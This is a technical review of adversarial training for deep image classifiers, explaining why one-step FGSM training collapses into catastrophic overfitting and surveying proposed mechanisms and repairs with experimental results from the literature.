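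*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) uses another noise-based measure, which compares the loss at a point between two random perturbations of an image with the corresponding weighted average of their losses. Over 10,000 ImageNet photographs, the difference was about 100 times smaller for robustly trained models than for an ordinary one. This is good evidence that robust training makes the loss more linear in typical directions, but the measure has the same weakness at the corners. γ avoids this weakness because it covers every point of the ball, but computing it requires a search that may fail.

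### No efficient attack is exact for every network

Taking more steps cannot remove the gap in general, because finding the worst perturbation of a ReLU network is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time attack finds it for every network.

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) gives a short example based on the maximum-cut problem. This NP-hard problem is to split the points of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. In the example, each point i has a pixel xᵢ between 0 and 1, and the network computes the sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all edges. One hidden layer is enough, since |xᵢ − xⱼ| = max(0, xᵢ − xⱼ) + max(0, xⱼ − xᵢ).

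The output is a convex function of each pixel when the others are fixed, so each pixel can be moved to one of its two extreme values without lowering the output. The maximum is therefore reached at some corner of the box, where every pixel is 0 or 1. At a corner, an edge adds 1 to the output exactly when it joins a pixel at 0 to a pixel at 1, so the highest output is the size of the graph's maximum cut.

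The box is a max-norm ball of radius 0.5 around a uniformly grey image. At its centre all the differences are zero, and standard software returns a zero gradient, so FGSM does not move. PGD can fail too, even from a random start. In a ring of four pixels, with an edge between each pair of neighbours, the best corner is (0, 1, 0, 1), with an output of 4. PGD reaches it only if the two brightest pixels start opposite each other, which happens a third of the time. Otherwise, two of the pixels lie between their neighbours in brightness, so their gradient is zero, and the output stops at 2.

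With four pixels, a few restarts solve the problem. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) proves the general result for the case adversarial training needs, a loss maximised over a box, and credits the main idea to Guy Katz and colleagues. The difficulty does not depend on the box, since Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) show in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* that checking a bound on the output is hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, over any set of inputs that contains a small open region.

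Even approximating the worst case is hard in general. A moderately good attack is easy to find in the maximum-cut network, because a random corner cuts half of the edges on average. But *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that for ReLU networks as a class, approximating the maximum output within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard, again with a single hidden layer. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) considers the distance to the nearest adversarial example under the sum norm. It shows that for a network with n neurons, no polynomial-time method can guarantee an estimate of this distance within a factor of about ln n, unless P = NP.

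Listing the regions where a ReLU network is linear and solving a linear problem in each gives the exact worst case. A network with d inputs and one hidden layer of n units has at most about nᵈ regions. Two inputs and 100 units give around 10,000, which is manageable, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, too many for this method to be practical. The 2025 paper also shows that, under a standard assumption about how long logic problems take to solve, no method can be fundamentally faster than this.

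All of these results concern the hardest networks someone could construct, which may look nothing like trained ones. Soltanalian proved that exact checking remains hard in the worst case even after adding a little random noise to every weight, so the hardness does not depend on exact coincidences between weights. The proof relies on a standard assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP. He does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to check, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion note that exact methods have verified small adversarially trained ones.

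## What happens when a deep network is trained against a one-step attack?

At small radii, a deep network trained against FGSM becomes about as robust as one trained against a multi-step attack. At larger radii, its robustness grows for a while and then usually vanishes within an epoch or two, while its accuracy under FGSM jumps. Researchers had seen the result in trained networks for several years before anyone described the collapse during training.

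### Early results, 2014 to 2017

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on MNIST with a loss that gave equal weight to each clean image and its FGSM version. Its error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. A network trained instead on images with ±ε added to each pixel at random still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples.

The 17.9% error was measured with the same attack that the network trained against, and the paper reports no test with a multi-step attack. FGSM examples computed on an ordinary network caused a higher error, 19.6%, on the trained one. This is slightly odd, because an attacker who can use the network's own gradient should do at least as well as one who uses another network's.

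Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, moved the method to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained Inception v3, a deep image classifier, on batches that were half clean and half perturbed, with a random radius of up to 16/255 for each perturbed image. Their preferred attack was a variant of FGSM that steps towards the class the network considers least likely. At ε = 8/255, they measured these accuracies:

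| Attack at test time | Ordinary training | One-step training |
|---|---|---|
| One step towards the least likely class | 27.2% | 74.5% |
| Many steps towards the least likely class | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Many FGSM steps | 26.4% | 23.5% |

Training on one-step examples brought accuracy under a one-step attack close to the clean accuracy of about 77%, but it gave almost no protection against iterative attacks. Kurakin and colleagues also trained on iterative examples without success and suggested that much larger networks might be necessary.

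In 2017, Mądry and colleagues succeeded with multi-step training on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but found that networks trained with FGSM at large radii had no robustness against PGD. They noted that at smaller radii the loss is often linear enough for FGSM to find nearly the same examples as PGD.

### Label leaking

When Kurakin and colleagues trained with plain FGSM, the network classified 76.6% of clean images correctly but between 86.2% and 88.7% of FGSM images, depending on the radius. The attack made the images easier to classify, an effect they called label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute its gradient, so the perturbation contains information about the label, and they believed that a one-step perturbation is simple enough for a network to recognise.

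Against a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM adds the same perturbation to every example in a class, so the perturbation completely reveals the label. The linear classifier cannot use this information to gain accuracy, because the attack lowers every margin, and its accuracy under FGSM can therefore never exceed its clean accuracy. A deep network can respond to the perturbation non-linearly, so its accuracy can be higher on FGSM examples than on clean ones.

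In the ImageNet experiments, label leaking disappeared when the attack did not use the true label or when it took several steps. However, *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking with attacks that did not use the true labels, so leaked information is probably not the full explanation.

Kurakin and colleagues also checked the 2014 MNIST network for label leaking. They counted a label as leaked if the network correctly classified an adversarial image made with the true label but misclassified one made without it. At ε = 0.3, 79 of the 10,000 test images had leaked labels. The attack caused far more errors than that, which explains why nobody had noticed the effect.

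### Gradient masking

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) examined the ImageNet network trained with the least-likely-class attack and found that one-step attacks on it had become weak. This is an example of gradient masking, in which the gradient at the input gives little indication of where the loss is high. Attacks that rely on that gradient fail even though harmful perturbations still exist.

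On an ordinary Inception v3, the one-step attack reached on average 19% of the highest loss that an iterative attack found, compared with 7% on the adversarially trained version. The average cosine between the one-step and multi-step perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The gradient was longer on average in the trained network (0.17 against 0.10), so a flat loss was not the cause.

Tramèr and colleagues exposed the problem by adding a random step to the attack. They moved every pixel by ε/2 in a random direction, then took one gradient step of size ε/2 from there. At ε = 16/256, this change raised the trained network's error from 26.6% to 64.8%. An attack with two gradient steps and no random step reached only 58.3%, so the gradient at the clean image gave a worse first step than a random direction did.

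Perturbations computed on the trained network were also weaker against a separate, undefended network, where they caused an error of 31.1%, compared with 39.2% for perturbations computed on the ordinary Inception v3. This shows that training had weakened the attack itself. If training had only taught the network to resist a particular kind of perturbation, those perturbations should have stayed just as harmful to other networks.

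Tramèr and colleagues explain this by noting that a flexible enough network can make its loss under FGSM small in two ways. It can make the loss small throughout the ball, which is the goal of training, or it can shape the loss so that FGSM finds a point where the loss is low while it stays high elsewhere in the ball.

A linear classifier has only the first option, because its score is linear inside the ball whatever its weights, so its loss under FGSM is always its worst-case loss. In a deep network, the two losses can differ. In the earlier overshoot example, the attack ended below the clean loss, which would count as a success in FGSM training.

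Goodfellow and colleagues had seen this flexibility as an advantage of deep networks. Unlike a linear model, a deep network can be constant near each training point and still give different points different outputs. It can therefore represent a robust classifier, but the FGSM loss does not guarantee that training will find one.

Tramèr and colleagues also trained an MNIST network against their randomised attack. It classified over 90% of images correctly under that attack but only 18.0% under twenty-step PGD. Wong and colleagues later repeated this training method with ten random seeds. Robust accuracy averaged 34.58% with a standard deviation of 36.06 percentage points, so the outcome depended heavily on the seed.

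### The collapse during training

In 2020, Wong and colleagues measured accuracy under PGD during FGSM training on CIFAR-10. The network was reasonably robust until this accuracy fell to zero within a couple of epochs, which they named catastrophic overfitting. At ε = 8/255, the finished networks averaged 85.18% accuracy on clean test images and 0.00% under PGD, while copies saved before the collapse had 38.86% under PGD.

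The network has overfitted to the one-step attack. This differs from the usual kind of overfitting, in which a model does well on its training data and badly on new data, because accuracy under PGD falls to zero on the training images as well.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured the collapse in more detail. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at ε = 8/255, and around epoch 23 its test results changed as follows:

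| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Before the collapse, the average loss under PGD never exceeded the average loss under FGSM by more than 5%. For more than twenty epochs, one step solved the inner maximisation about as well as PGD, almost as it would for a linear model. Just before the collapse, gradient alignment was even higher than the 0.85 measured before training. Afterwards it was 0.05, so the gradients at an image and at a random nearby point were almost perpendicular. Two unrelated directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value, so the gradient at the clean image then carried very little information about the rest of the ball.

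The result held across five random seeds, with the finished networks averaging 0.02% accuracy under PGD. Their clean accuracy averaged 85.16%, higher than the 81.88% of networks trained with ten-step PGD. Someone who tracked only clean accuracy and accuracy under FGSM would think training was going very well. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw the same pattern around epoch 6 even in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters, trained at ε = 10/255.

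A collapsed network can be vulnerable to FGSM at step sizes other than the one used in training. Teymourian and colleagues tested a network that had collapsed during training at 8/255 and found that its accuracy remained high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255. This cannot happen with a two-class linear classifier, because FGSM reduces every margin by an amount proportional to the step size, so a smaller step never does more damage. Kurakin and colleagues had seen a similar problem in 2016. Their networks became robust only at the training radius when it was fixed, so they drew a random radius for each image.

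### The collapse batch by batch

An epoch contains hundreds of weight updates, so measurements taken once per epoch can make a fast change look instantaneous. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) repeated FGSM training with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and saved the weights much more often. The collapse happened between epochs 19 and 21 in all three runs. Most of the drop in accuracy under ten-step PGD took place within 75 batches.

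In one stretch of 100 batches, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the perturbations from the training attack and PGD fell from 0.82 to zero.

In the 200 to 300 batches before accuracy under PGD moved, this cosine fell from 0.79 to 0.32. In a run by Teymourian and colleagues, gradient alignment started to drop only about 50 batches before the FGSM and PGD accuracies visibly separated. A check at the end of each epoch could easily miss either warning.

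Pan found that about 16% of the initially robust images lost their robustness at least 100 batches before the median image did. Images that lost it early tended to start with small margins. In a second, independently trained network, images lost their robustness in a similar order (a rank correlation of 0.48).

A weak iterative attack can also fail to reveal the collapse. Under PGD with three steps of 2/255, which can move a pixel by at most 6/255 from the clean image, accuracy rose to 86% while accuracy under ten-step PGD collapsed.

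### Radius and dataset

Training does not collapse when the radius is small enough. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained networks at every whole multiple of 1/255 up to 16/255 on CIFAR-10 and up to 12/255 on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. All the training methods they compared did about equally well up to 6/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on SVHN. Images in the two datasets are the same size, so the number of pixels cannot explain why these limits differ.

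The table gives accuracy under PGD-50-10 at the end of training, with each network tested at its training radius. The ImageNet comparison did not include ten-step PGD training.

| Dataset | ε | FGSM | FGSM-RS | Ten-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.02% | 45.10% | 50.04% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 33.24% |
| SVHN | 8/255 | 0.04% | 0.00% | 52.08% |
| SVHN | 12/255 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 38.32% |
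| ImageNet | 2/255 | 42.1% | 41.1% | |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 30.6% | 27.8% | |
| ImageNet | 6/255 | 20.6% | 0.1% | |

Training against a two-step attack can also fail. At 16/255 on CIFAR-10, two-step PGD training averaged 9.92% with a standard deviation of 14 points, because it collapsed with some seeds but not others.

On ImageNet, neither FGSM nor FGSM-RS collapsed at 2/255 or 4/255. Gradient alignment declined gradually over the epochs, as it does in PGD training. At 6/255, FGSM-RS collapsed after about three epochs while plain FGSM did not, the reverse of what happened on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. This may be chance, because Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not have the resources to repeat the ImageNet runs with different seeds.

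These thresholds depend on the training schedule as well as the dataset. According to Wong and colleagues, the learning-rate schedule and the number of epochs affect how likely a collapse is, and the CIFAR-10 and SVHN limits come from short runs of 30 and 15 epochs.

Training at too large a radius can also leave a network less robust at small radii. The ImageNet network that Kurakin and colleagues trained at radii up to 16/255 was 30.0% accurate under iterative FGSM at only 2/255, slightly worse than the 31.4% of an ordinary network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's network, trained with FGSM at 2/255, was 42.1% accurate at that radius under a much stronger attack, even though its clean accuracy was about 16 points lower. The two training methods differ in other ways, including the share of clean images in each batch, but the radius is the most likely reason for the gap.

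## Why does training destroy the local linearity that one step depends on?

A deep network can lower its FGSM training loss without becoming robust, by keeping the loss low only at the corner of the perturbation box that FGSM returns. Most explanations of catastrophic overfitting start from this possibility. They differ on what triggers the collapse in robustness, and on whether the training loss pushes the weights towards it or merely fails to prevent it.

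### The incentive to bend the loss

Tramèr and colleagues compare the outcome to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its formal objective in a way its designers did not intend. This can happen because the weights affect both halves of the min-max problem, determining both the loss and how well the attack works.

An ordinary weight update can produce the bend. The update treats the perturbation as a constant, so it doesn't directly account for where FGSM will land next time. It lowers the loss only at the current FGSM point, and in a deep network the loss halfway between the clean input and that point can stay as high as before. If the signs of the gradient at the clean input don't change, FGSM returns to the same corner, where the loss is now low, as in the earlier overshoot example.

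A small radius makes it harder for curvature in the loss to make FGSM harmless. Suppose the loss initially rises at rate s along the FGSM direction and bends downwards with constant curvature H. At distance r it has changed by sr − ½Hr², which is zero when H = 2s/r. Halving the radius therefore doubles the curvature needed, which may partly explain why training is stable at small radii.

The incentive doesn't explain when training collapses or which part of the network changes. A network could in principle reach a locally nonlinear solution from the start, yet FGSM training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 can run for about twenty epochs before it collapses.

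### A dip at the training distance

Teymourian and colleagues call the bent shape "epsilon overfitting". Their collapsed network resisted FGSM at 6/255 but not at 2/255. They also stepped in the opposite direction, which should make an image easier to classify. With these steps, accuracy was high at 2/255 but dropped sharply at 6/255. The loss therefore rises and falls several times along a single line through the image.

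After the collapse, more FGSM examples have a lower loss than their clean originals. Teymourian and colleagues found that most of these examples appear when the test uses the same step size as training. They argue that a large, fixed step lets the network reduce the loss only in the narrow regions that the attack reaches.

Two earlier papers also found that a collapsed model's loss can be higher inside the perturbation ball than at its edge. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) tested FGSM perturbations at 20%, 60% and 100% of full length. The shorter perturbations were weaker against a robust model, as expected, but stronger against a collapsed one. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) caused a collapse by raising the step size of FGSM-RS to 14/255, and the loss was then highest in the middle of the ball.

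The 2022 paper also trained networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 grouped by the length of the input gradient. As the step size grew, the networks trained on long-gradient subsets collapsed first. This is causal evidence that both the step size and the choice of training images affect collapse. The result also fits Pan's finding that images with small margins lose robustness early, because for given weights the cross-entropy gradient is longer when the margin is small.

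However, a fixed perturbation length alone does not cause the collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained networks with ten-step PGD but moved every final perturbation to a corner of the ball, so that each pixel always changed by the full 8/255. These networks reached 50.64% robust accuracy, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training and 0% for FGSM training. The experiment also counts against Wong and colleagues' proposal that random starts help because they produce perturbations inside the ball as well as at its corners.

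FGSM goes to the corner that the clean gradient points to, so a dip in the loss at that corner is enough to defeat it. PGD can turn towards a different corner.

### Is the max norm to blame?

Most reports of catastrophic overfitting concern the max norm. Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with one-step attacks. Training collapsed under the max norm at 8/255 but stayed stable under the Euclidean norm at 32/255.

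The comparison changes the size of the perturbation as well as its shape. A max-norm step of 8/255 has a Euclidean length of 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74. The Euclidean step was 0.125 long, about 14 times shorter, so it crossed much less of the curved region.

Mehouachi and Jabari also tried norms between these two. The p-norm of a perturbation is (Σ|δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), which is the Euclidean norm at p = 2 and approaches the max norm as p grows. With the radius fixed at 8/255, training with p of 32 or more collapsed later than max-norm training, while lower values avoided the collapse but gave less robustness to max-norm attacks. This comparison also changes both the shape and the length of the perturbations. At the same radius, the longest perturbation for p = 32 has a Euclidean length about 22% shorter than a corner of the max-norm ball, and the difference grows as p decreases.

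Their proposed mechanism is that a few pixels come to dominate the gradient. They measure this with a participation ratio,

(Σ|gᵢ|)² / Σgᵢ²

where g is the input gradient. The ratio is 1 if a single pixel has all of the gradient and d if all pixels have equal shares. For the gradient (0.9, −0.02, 0.3), it is 1.65 out of a possible 3. Dividing by d and taking the square root gives the cosine between the gradient and its sign vector, here 0.74. When the ratio is low, most of the FGSM step goes into pixels that barely affect the loss according to the gradient.

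The participation ratio fell sharply when the collapse began, but this is only a correlation. A linear classifier can also have a low ratio, and FGSM is still exact for it, so concentrated gradients can make the attack inaccurate only if the loss is also curved.

Collapse does not require the max norm. Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, produced it under Euclidean perturbations by changing the training images. They also note that N-FGSM, a later one-step method, prevents collapse while using larger perturbations than FGSM-RS. Shorter steps reduce the linear approximation's error, but step length cannot fully explain the collapse.

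### One filter, or the whole network?

The four-filter network that Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained at ε = 10/255 shows where the curvature comes from. After the collapse, one filter resembled a Laplace filter, which detects edges by comparing each pixel with its neighbours. This filter and its outgoing weights kept growing, while the other three filters changed much less in size.

A Laplace filter amplifies noise. A simple version multiplies the central pixel by 8 and each of its eight neighbours by −1, then adds the results, so its output is zero on any uniform patch. If the central pixel rises by 10/255 and each neighbour falls by 10/255, the output rises to 0.63, which can switch on a ReLU unit that was off.

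On clean images, the filter's output was mostly negative, so few of its ReLU units were on. Random noise switched on nearly half of them. Suppose the filter covers 1,000 patches with equal outgoing weights, and 20 units are on for the clean image. With noise, 500 are on, including 10 of the original 20. Each unit that is on contributes to the input gradient at its own patch, so the cosine between the clean and noisy gradients is 10/√(20 × 500), or 0.1.

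Setting the filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, about its value before the collapse. The filter therefore caused most of the loss of alignment in the finished network. The experiment does not explain why training enlarged the filter.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not find particular filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks. Pan looked for a concentrated change by comparing a ResNet-18's weights before and after the collapse. Eight weight tensors, all in later convolutional layers, accounted for 58% of the squared change. Pan then restored the fifth of the tensors that had changed most to their earlier values. This raised accuracy under ten-step PGD from 4.3% to only 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse.

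This suggests that the damage is spread across the network, but the test is crude because layers from two checkpoints may not work well together. Restoring a random set of the same size reduced accuracy to 1.0%.

*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a pattern closer to the single-filter case. The collapsed networks had some weights much larger than the average for their layer. Penalising these outliers during training prevented the collapse in all three runs at 16/255, whereas an ordinary penalty on squared weights did not. The outliers may be necessary for the collapse to start even if removing a few of them afterwards cannot undo it.

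### Easy features as the trigger

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues provide the best causal evidence about what triggers the collapse, because they could cause or prevent it by changing the data. They added a faint, coarse pattern of lighter and darker areas to every CIFAR-10 image, raising or lowering each pixel by an amount β. Each class had its own pattern, so the patterns perfectly predicted the label, and they were easy to learn.

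They then trained networks with FGSM at several radii. On the original images, training was stable at 4/255 and 6/255. At these same radii, it collapsed when β was close to ε:

- When β was much smaller than ε, the network ignored the patterns and its robust accuracy was about the same as on the original images.
- When β was close to ε, robust accuracy fell to zero.
- When β was much larger than ε, the patterns alone were enough for high robust accuracy.

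The middle case is difficult because the pattern barely survives an attack. With β = 8/255 and ε = 6/255, an attacker can reduce the pattern's strength to 2/255, and the coarse light and dark areas in natural images can easily hide a pattern that weak. A robust network therefore has to combine the pattern with the original content of the image.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested what each network relied on by showing it images that carried the pattern of a different class. The PGD-trained network lost some accuracy, so it was using both the pattern and the image. The accuracy of a network from ordinary training fell almost to zero, so it was using only the pattern. The FGSM-trained network behaved like the PGD-trained one until it collapsed around epoch 8, and then behaved like the network from ordinary training.

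The curvature of the loss rose steeply in both adversarially trained networks before the collapse. It then levelled off under PGD but kept climbing under FGSM, ending 100 times higher. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues propose that the curvature first rises because the network has to become more non-linear to combine two kinds of features. Once the loss is curved enough to make FGSM fail, training no longer requires robustness, and the network goes back to the easy features.

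One experiment tested the first part of this explanation by removing from each image everything that overlapped with the patterns, so that combining the two sources was no longer necessary. FGSM training did not collapse at any of the previously tested combinations of β and ε, and the curvature stayed low.

Simple classifiers trained to recognise the original images from the networks' internal features provide further evidence for the second part. Under PGD training, these classifiers became steadily more accurate as the curvature rose. Under FGSM training, they improved at first but got worse after the collapse, even though the curvature remained high, because the network had stopped extracting information from the original images.

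On this account, clean accuracy rises during a natural collapse because the network returns to features that help on clean images but fail under attack.

The evidence is weaker for unmodified images. Curvature rises in the same two stages during FGSM training on the original CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and removing the images' high-frequency detail prevents the collapse at that radius. Robust accuracy then reaches 47.0%, close to the 49.7% of PGD training on the same filtered images. But at 16/255, training on the filtered images still collapses, with 0.0% robust accuracy. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues suspect that a wider set of features is involved at the larger radius.

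The injected patterns can also produce a stronger collapse than usual. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, FGSM training at 4/255 distorted the loss so much that even PGD, which takes many steps, failed to find harmful perturbations. AutoAttack found them, so the networks were not robust.

### Labels hidden in the perturbation

According to another group of explanations, which extend the older idea of label leaking, a collapsed network predicts the label from the perturbation itself. *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2023) calls this effect self-fitting. In its account, the perturbation carries information that the network can recognise, so it can classify the example without using the image. As evidence, the paper reports that different channels in the first layer respond to different types of examples.

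Zhao and colleagues compare this with a backdoor attack, in which someone plants a small trigger pattern in the training data so that the model gives a chosen answer whenever the pattern appears. They propose that FGSM perturbations contain a weak trigger for each class. To test this, they kept a running average of each class's perturbations and added a penalty when new perturbations resembled it. With this penalty, final accuracy under ten-step PGD rose from 0.00% to 33.99% in FGSM-RS training on CIFAR-10 at 16/255.

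The penalty prevents the collapse, but it may do so for another reason, since it also changes how the gradients behave during training. Other measurements in the same paper fit the trigger account less well. In a stable network, the perturbations for different classes formed separate groups, but after the collapse the groups overlapped completely. If the perturbations carried strong class labels, the groups should have stayed apart. Zhao and colleagues respond that the triggers make up only a small part of each perturbation.

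Perturbations within a class were also less similar under FGSM training than under PGD training, although the network's predictions on them were more uniform. In the experiments with injected patterns, FGSM perturbations became noisy after the collapse and no longer lined up with the patterns, even though the network depended on those patterns to classify images. A network could use both easy image features and a faint signal in the perturbation, so both accounts could be true, but the evidence for the image features is much more direct.

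Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, measured a different change in features. Some features are useful for several classes, as wheels are for both cars and trucks. For each class, they recorded how much every feature in the last layer contributed to the class's score on adversarial examples. They then added up the positive similarities between the classes' feature contributions.

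With ten classes, there are 90 ordered pairs, so the total can be at most 90. In multi-step training at 8/255, it was 25.6 at the most robust checkpoint and 9.0 at the end of training. After a one-step network collapsed, it was 2.1. Wei and colleagues conclude that forgetting shared features is a mechanism behind the collapse. But this is only a correlation, and the loss of shared features could just as well be a consequence of the collapse. Wei and colleagues found that networks from ordinary training also use few shared features, so a network that has returned to ordinary features should have a low total whatever caused the collapse.

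### Pushed or drifting?

If the incentive argument is right, the weights move towards a collapse because this lowers the training loss. Pan proposes instead that they drift there because the training loss hardly changes along the way.

Every 100 batches, Pan saved both the current weights and a running average of recent ones. During the collapse, the current weights lost most of their robustness, while the averaged weights kept 44% to 46% accuracy under ten-step PGD. Part of this difference arises because each update replaces only 0.05% of the average, so after 100 batches it still consists of about 95% older weights.

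Pan then interpolated linearly from the averaged weights to the current ones, recomputing the FGSM attack at each point. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along the whole path, so no barrier of high loss separates the robust weights from the collapsed ones. The loss was also no lower at the collapsed end. On the paths that ended in collapsed weights, robust accuracy fell by 69% to 77% of its starting value, with the sharpest drop 60% to 80% of the way along.

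Pan concludes that the noise in training moves the weights sideways and that the loss provides no force to bring them back. This conflicts with the idea that the collapsed weights have a better training loss, but the measurement is not conclusive. The path starts from averaged weights, which may already have a lower loss than the raw weights had just before the collapse. Pan also trained with label smoothing, which lowers the target for the right class below the usual 100%. At Pan's setting of 0.4, under the usual definition, the loss for ten classes cannot fall below 1.44, while uniform guessing gives 2.30. A 7.5% change from a loss of 1.8 would then not be negligible, because it is about 16% of the distance between guessing and a perfect fit.

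Other results suggest that something pushes the weights toward the collapse. In the runs of Andriushchenko and Flammarion, test accuracy under FGSM doubled during the collapse, which is hard to reconcile with an unchanged FGSM loss. Pan also found that resetting the weights to their running average could not rescue plain FGSM training, because the average kept drifting. Pan attributes this to a persistent bias in the drift. Averaging would mostly cancel purely random movements, but not a bias that keeps moving the weights in the same direction.

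Pan's claim that the robust and collapsed weights lie close together has better support. In *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, Li, Jana and colleagues (2020) measured robust accuracy every ten batches in FGSM-RS runs. Even a run that looked stable from epoch to epoch suddenly lost its robustness and regained it within a few batches. When plain FGSM training collapsed, a few batches of PGD training restored robustness. Zhao and colleagues found that one epoch of training on clean images could also make one-step training work again, although the collapse tended to return.

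This also helps explain why plain FGSM training does not recover by itself. Once the attack is almost harmless, the training loss no longer reflects the damage that other perturbations can do. PGD finds those perturbations and puts them back into the loss. A random start can sometimes do the same, which would explain the brief recoveries in FGSM-RS training.

Chance strongly affects when a run collapses. Pan found that adding measurements during training changed which runs collapsed, because the measurements altered the sequence of random numbers. But chance may only delay collapse. Li and colleagues planned 100 epochs of FGSM-RS training for each of 25 random seeds, and every run collapsed before epoch 70. A steady push toward collapse, with random noise, would produce this pattern, but so could unbiased drift if the weights rarely drifted back after a collapse. Comparing the raw weights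 just before and just after a collapse, using the training loss without label smoothing, would distinguish these explanations more directly.

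## Can one-step training of deep networks be repaired?

Several changes to one-step training prevent catastrophic overfitting on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, often with little extra computation. Some shorten or vary the step, some penalise the network when its loss stops being linear, and some detect a collapse and undo it. Some of these changes make the single step better at maximising the loss, while others only keep the network from exploiting a poor step. Most later failed at a larger radius, on a longer schedule or on another dataset.

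### Shorter steps

Wong and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 with different starting points and step sizes, and tested them with fifty-step PGD and ten restarts:

| Start of the attack | Step size | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| Previous batch's perturbation | 8/255 | 86.02% | 42.37% | 12.2 |
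| Random | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| Random | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| Random | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| Seven-step PGD | | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

Of the three step sizes tried with a random start, only 16/255, or 2ε, is exact for a linear classifier, so someone relying on the linear argument would have chosen it. But when the deep network is trained with each of the three, training collapses only with that step size.

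Andriushchenko and Flammarion explain this by the length of the perturbation. A random start followed by a step of size α and clipping changes a pixel by a root mean square of

√( ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε) )

With a random start and ε = 8/255, the root-mean-square perturbation per coordinate is 6.5/255 for step size α = 8/255, 7.1/255 for α = 10/255 and the full 8/255 for α = 16/255. Shorter perturbations have smaller linear approximation errors, so a random start could help just by shortening them.

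To test this, they removed the randomness and ran plain FGSM with a step of 7/255. Over five seeds, the networks reached 45.35% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 45.60% for FGSM-RS and 36.35% for FGSM with the full step. All three figures come from checkpoints saved before any collapse, but the shorter step also worked without early stopping. The explanation also fits the 42.37% reached by starting from the previous batch's perturbation, since that start isn't freshly random.

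A shorter step doesn't solve the original inner maximisation any better. In a linear model, FGSM with a step of 7/255 is exact for a ball of radius 7/255 but too weak for one of radius 8/255. In a deep network, a single step happens to still work for the smaller ball.

FGSM-RS only works for a narrow range of radii. In 30-epoch runs on CIFAR-10, it extended the largest safe radius from 6/255 to 9/255, but its robust accuracy was zero at 10/255. Longer training removes this gain. On a 200-epoch schedule at 8/255, *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization* (2024) reports 91.21% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy for FGSM-RS, averaged over three seeds.

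### More noise and no clipping

If short perturbations were the only way to avoid a collapse, adding more noise should make things worse. De Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, found that it helps, provided the attack doesn't clip the result back into the ball. Their method, N-FGSM, trains on

x + η + ε · sign(∇ₓℓ(x + η, y; w))

where each entry of η is uniform between −2ε and 2ε. They treat the noise as data augmentation, like randomly cropping an image, and attack the noisy image instead of the clean one.

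With clipping, this much noise would weaken the attack. Suppose the noise raises a pixel by 1.5ε and the gradient step raises it by another ε. Clipping reduces the total change to ε, the same as if the noise alone had been clipped, so the gradient step has no effect. Without clipping, the pixel always receives its full gradient step and can end up as far as 3ε from its clean value.

For a linear classifier, N-FGSM is FGSM plus noise whose effects on the margin nearly cancel across pixels. The gradient step lowers the margin by the full ε Σ|wᵢ|, and with 3,072 equal weights, the noise typically changes this reduction by only about 2%. N-FGSM therefore doesn't weaken the attack as FGSM-RS does. Its perturbations are also large, with a root mean square change of about 1.53ε per pixel, or 12/255 at ε = 8/255.

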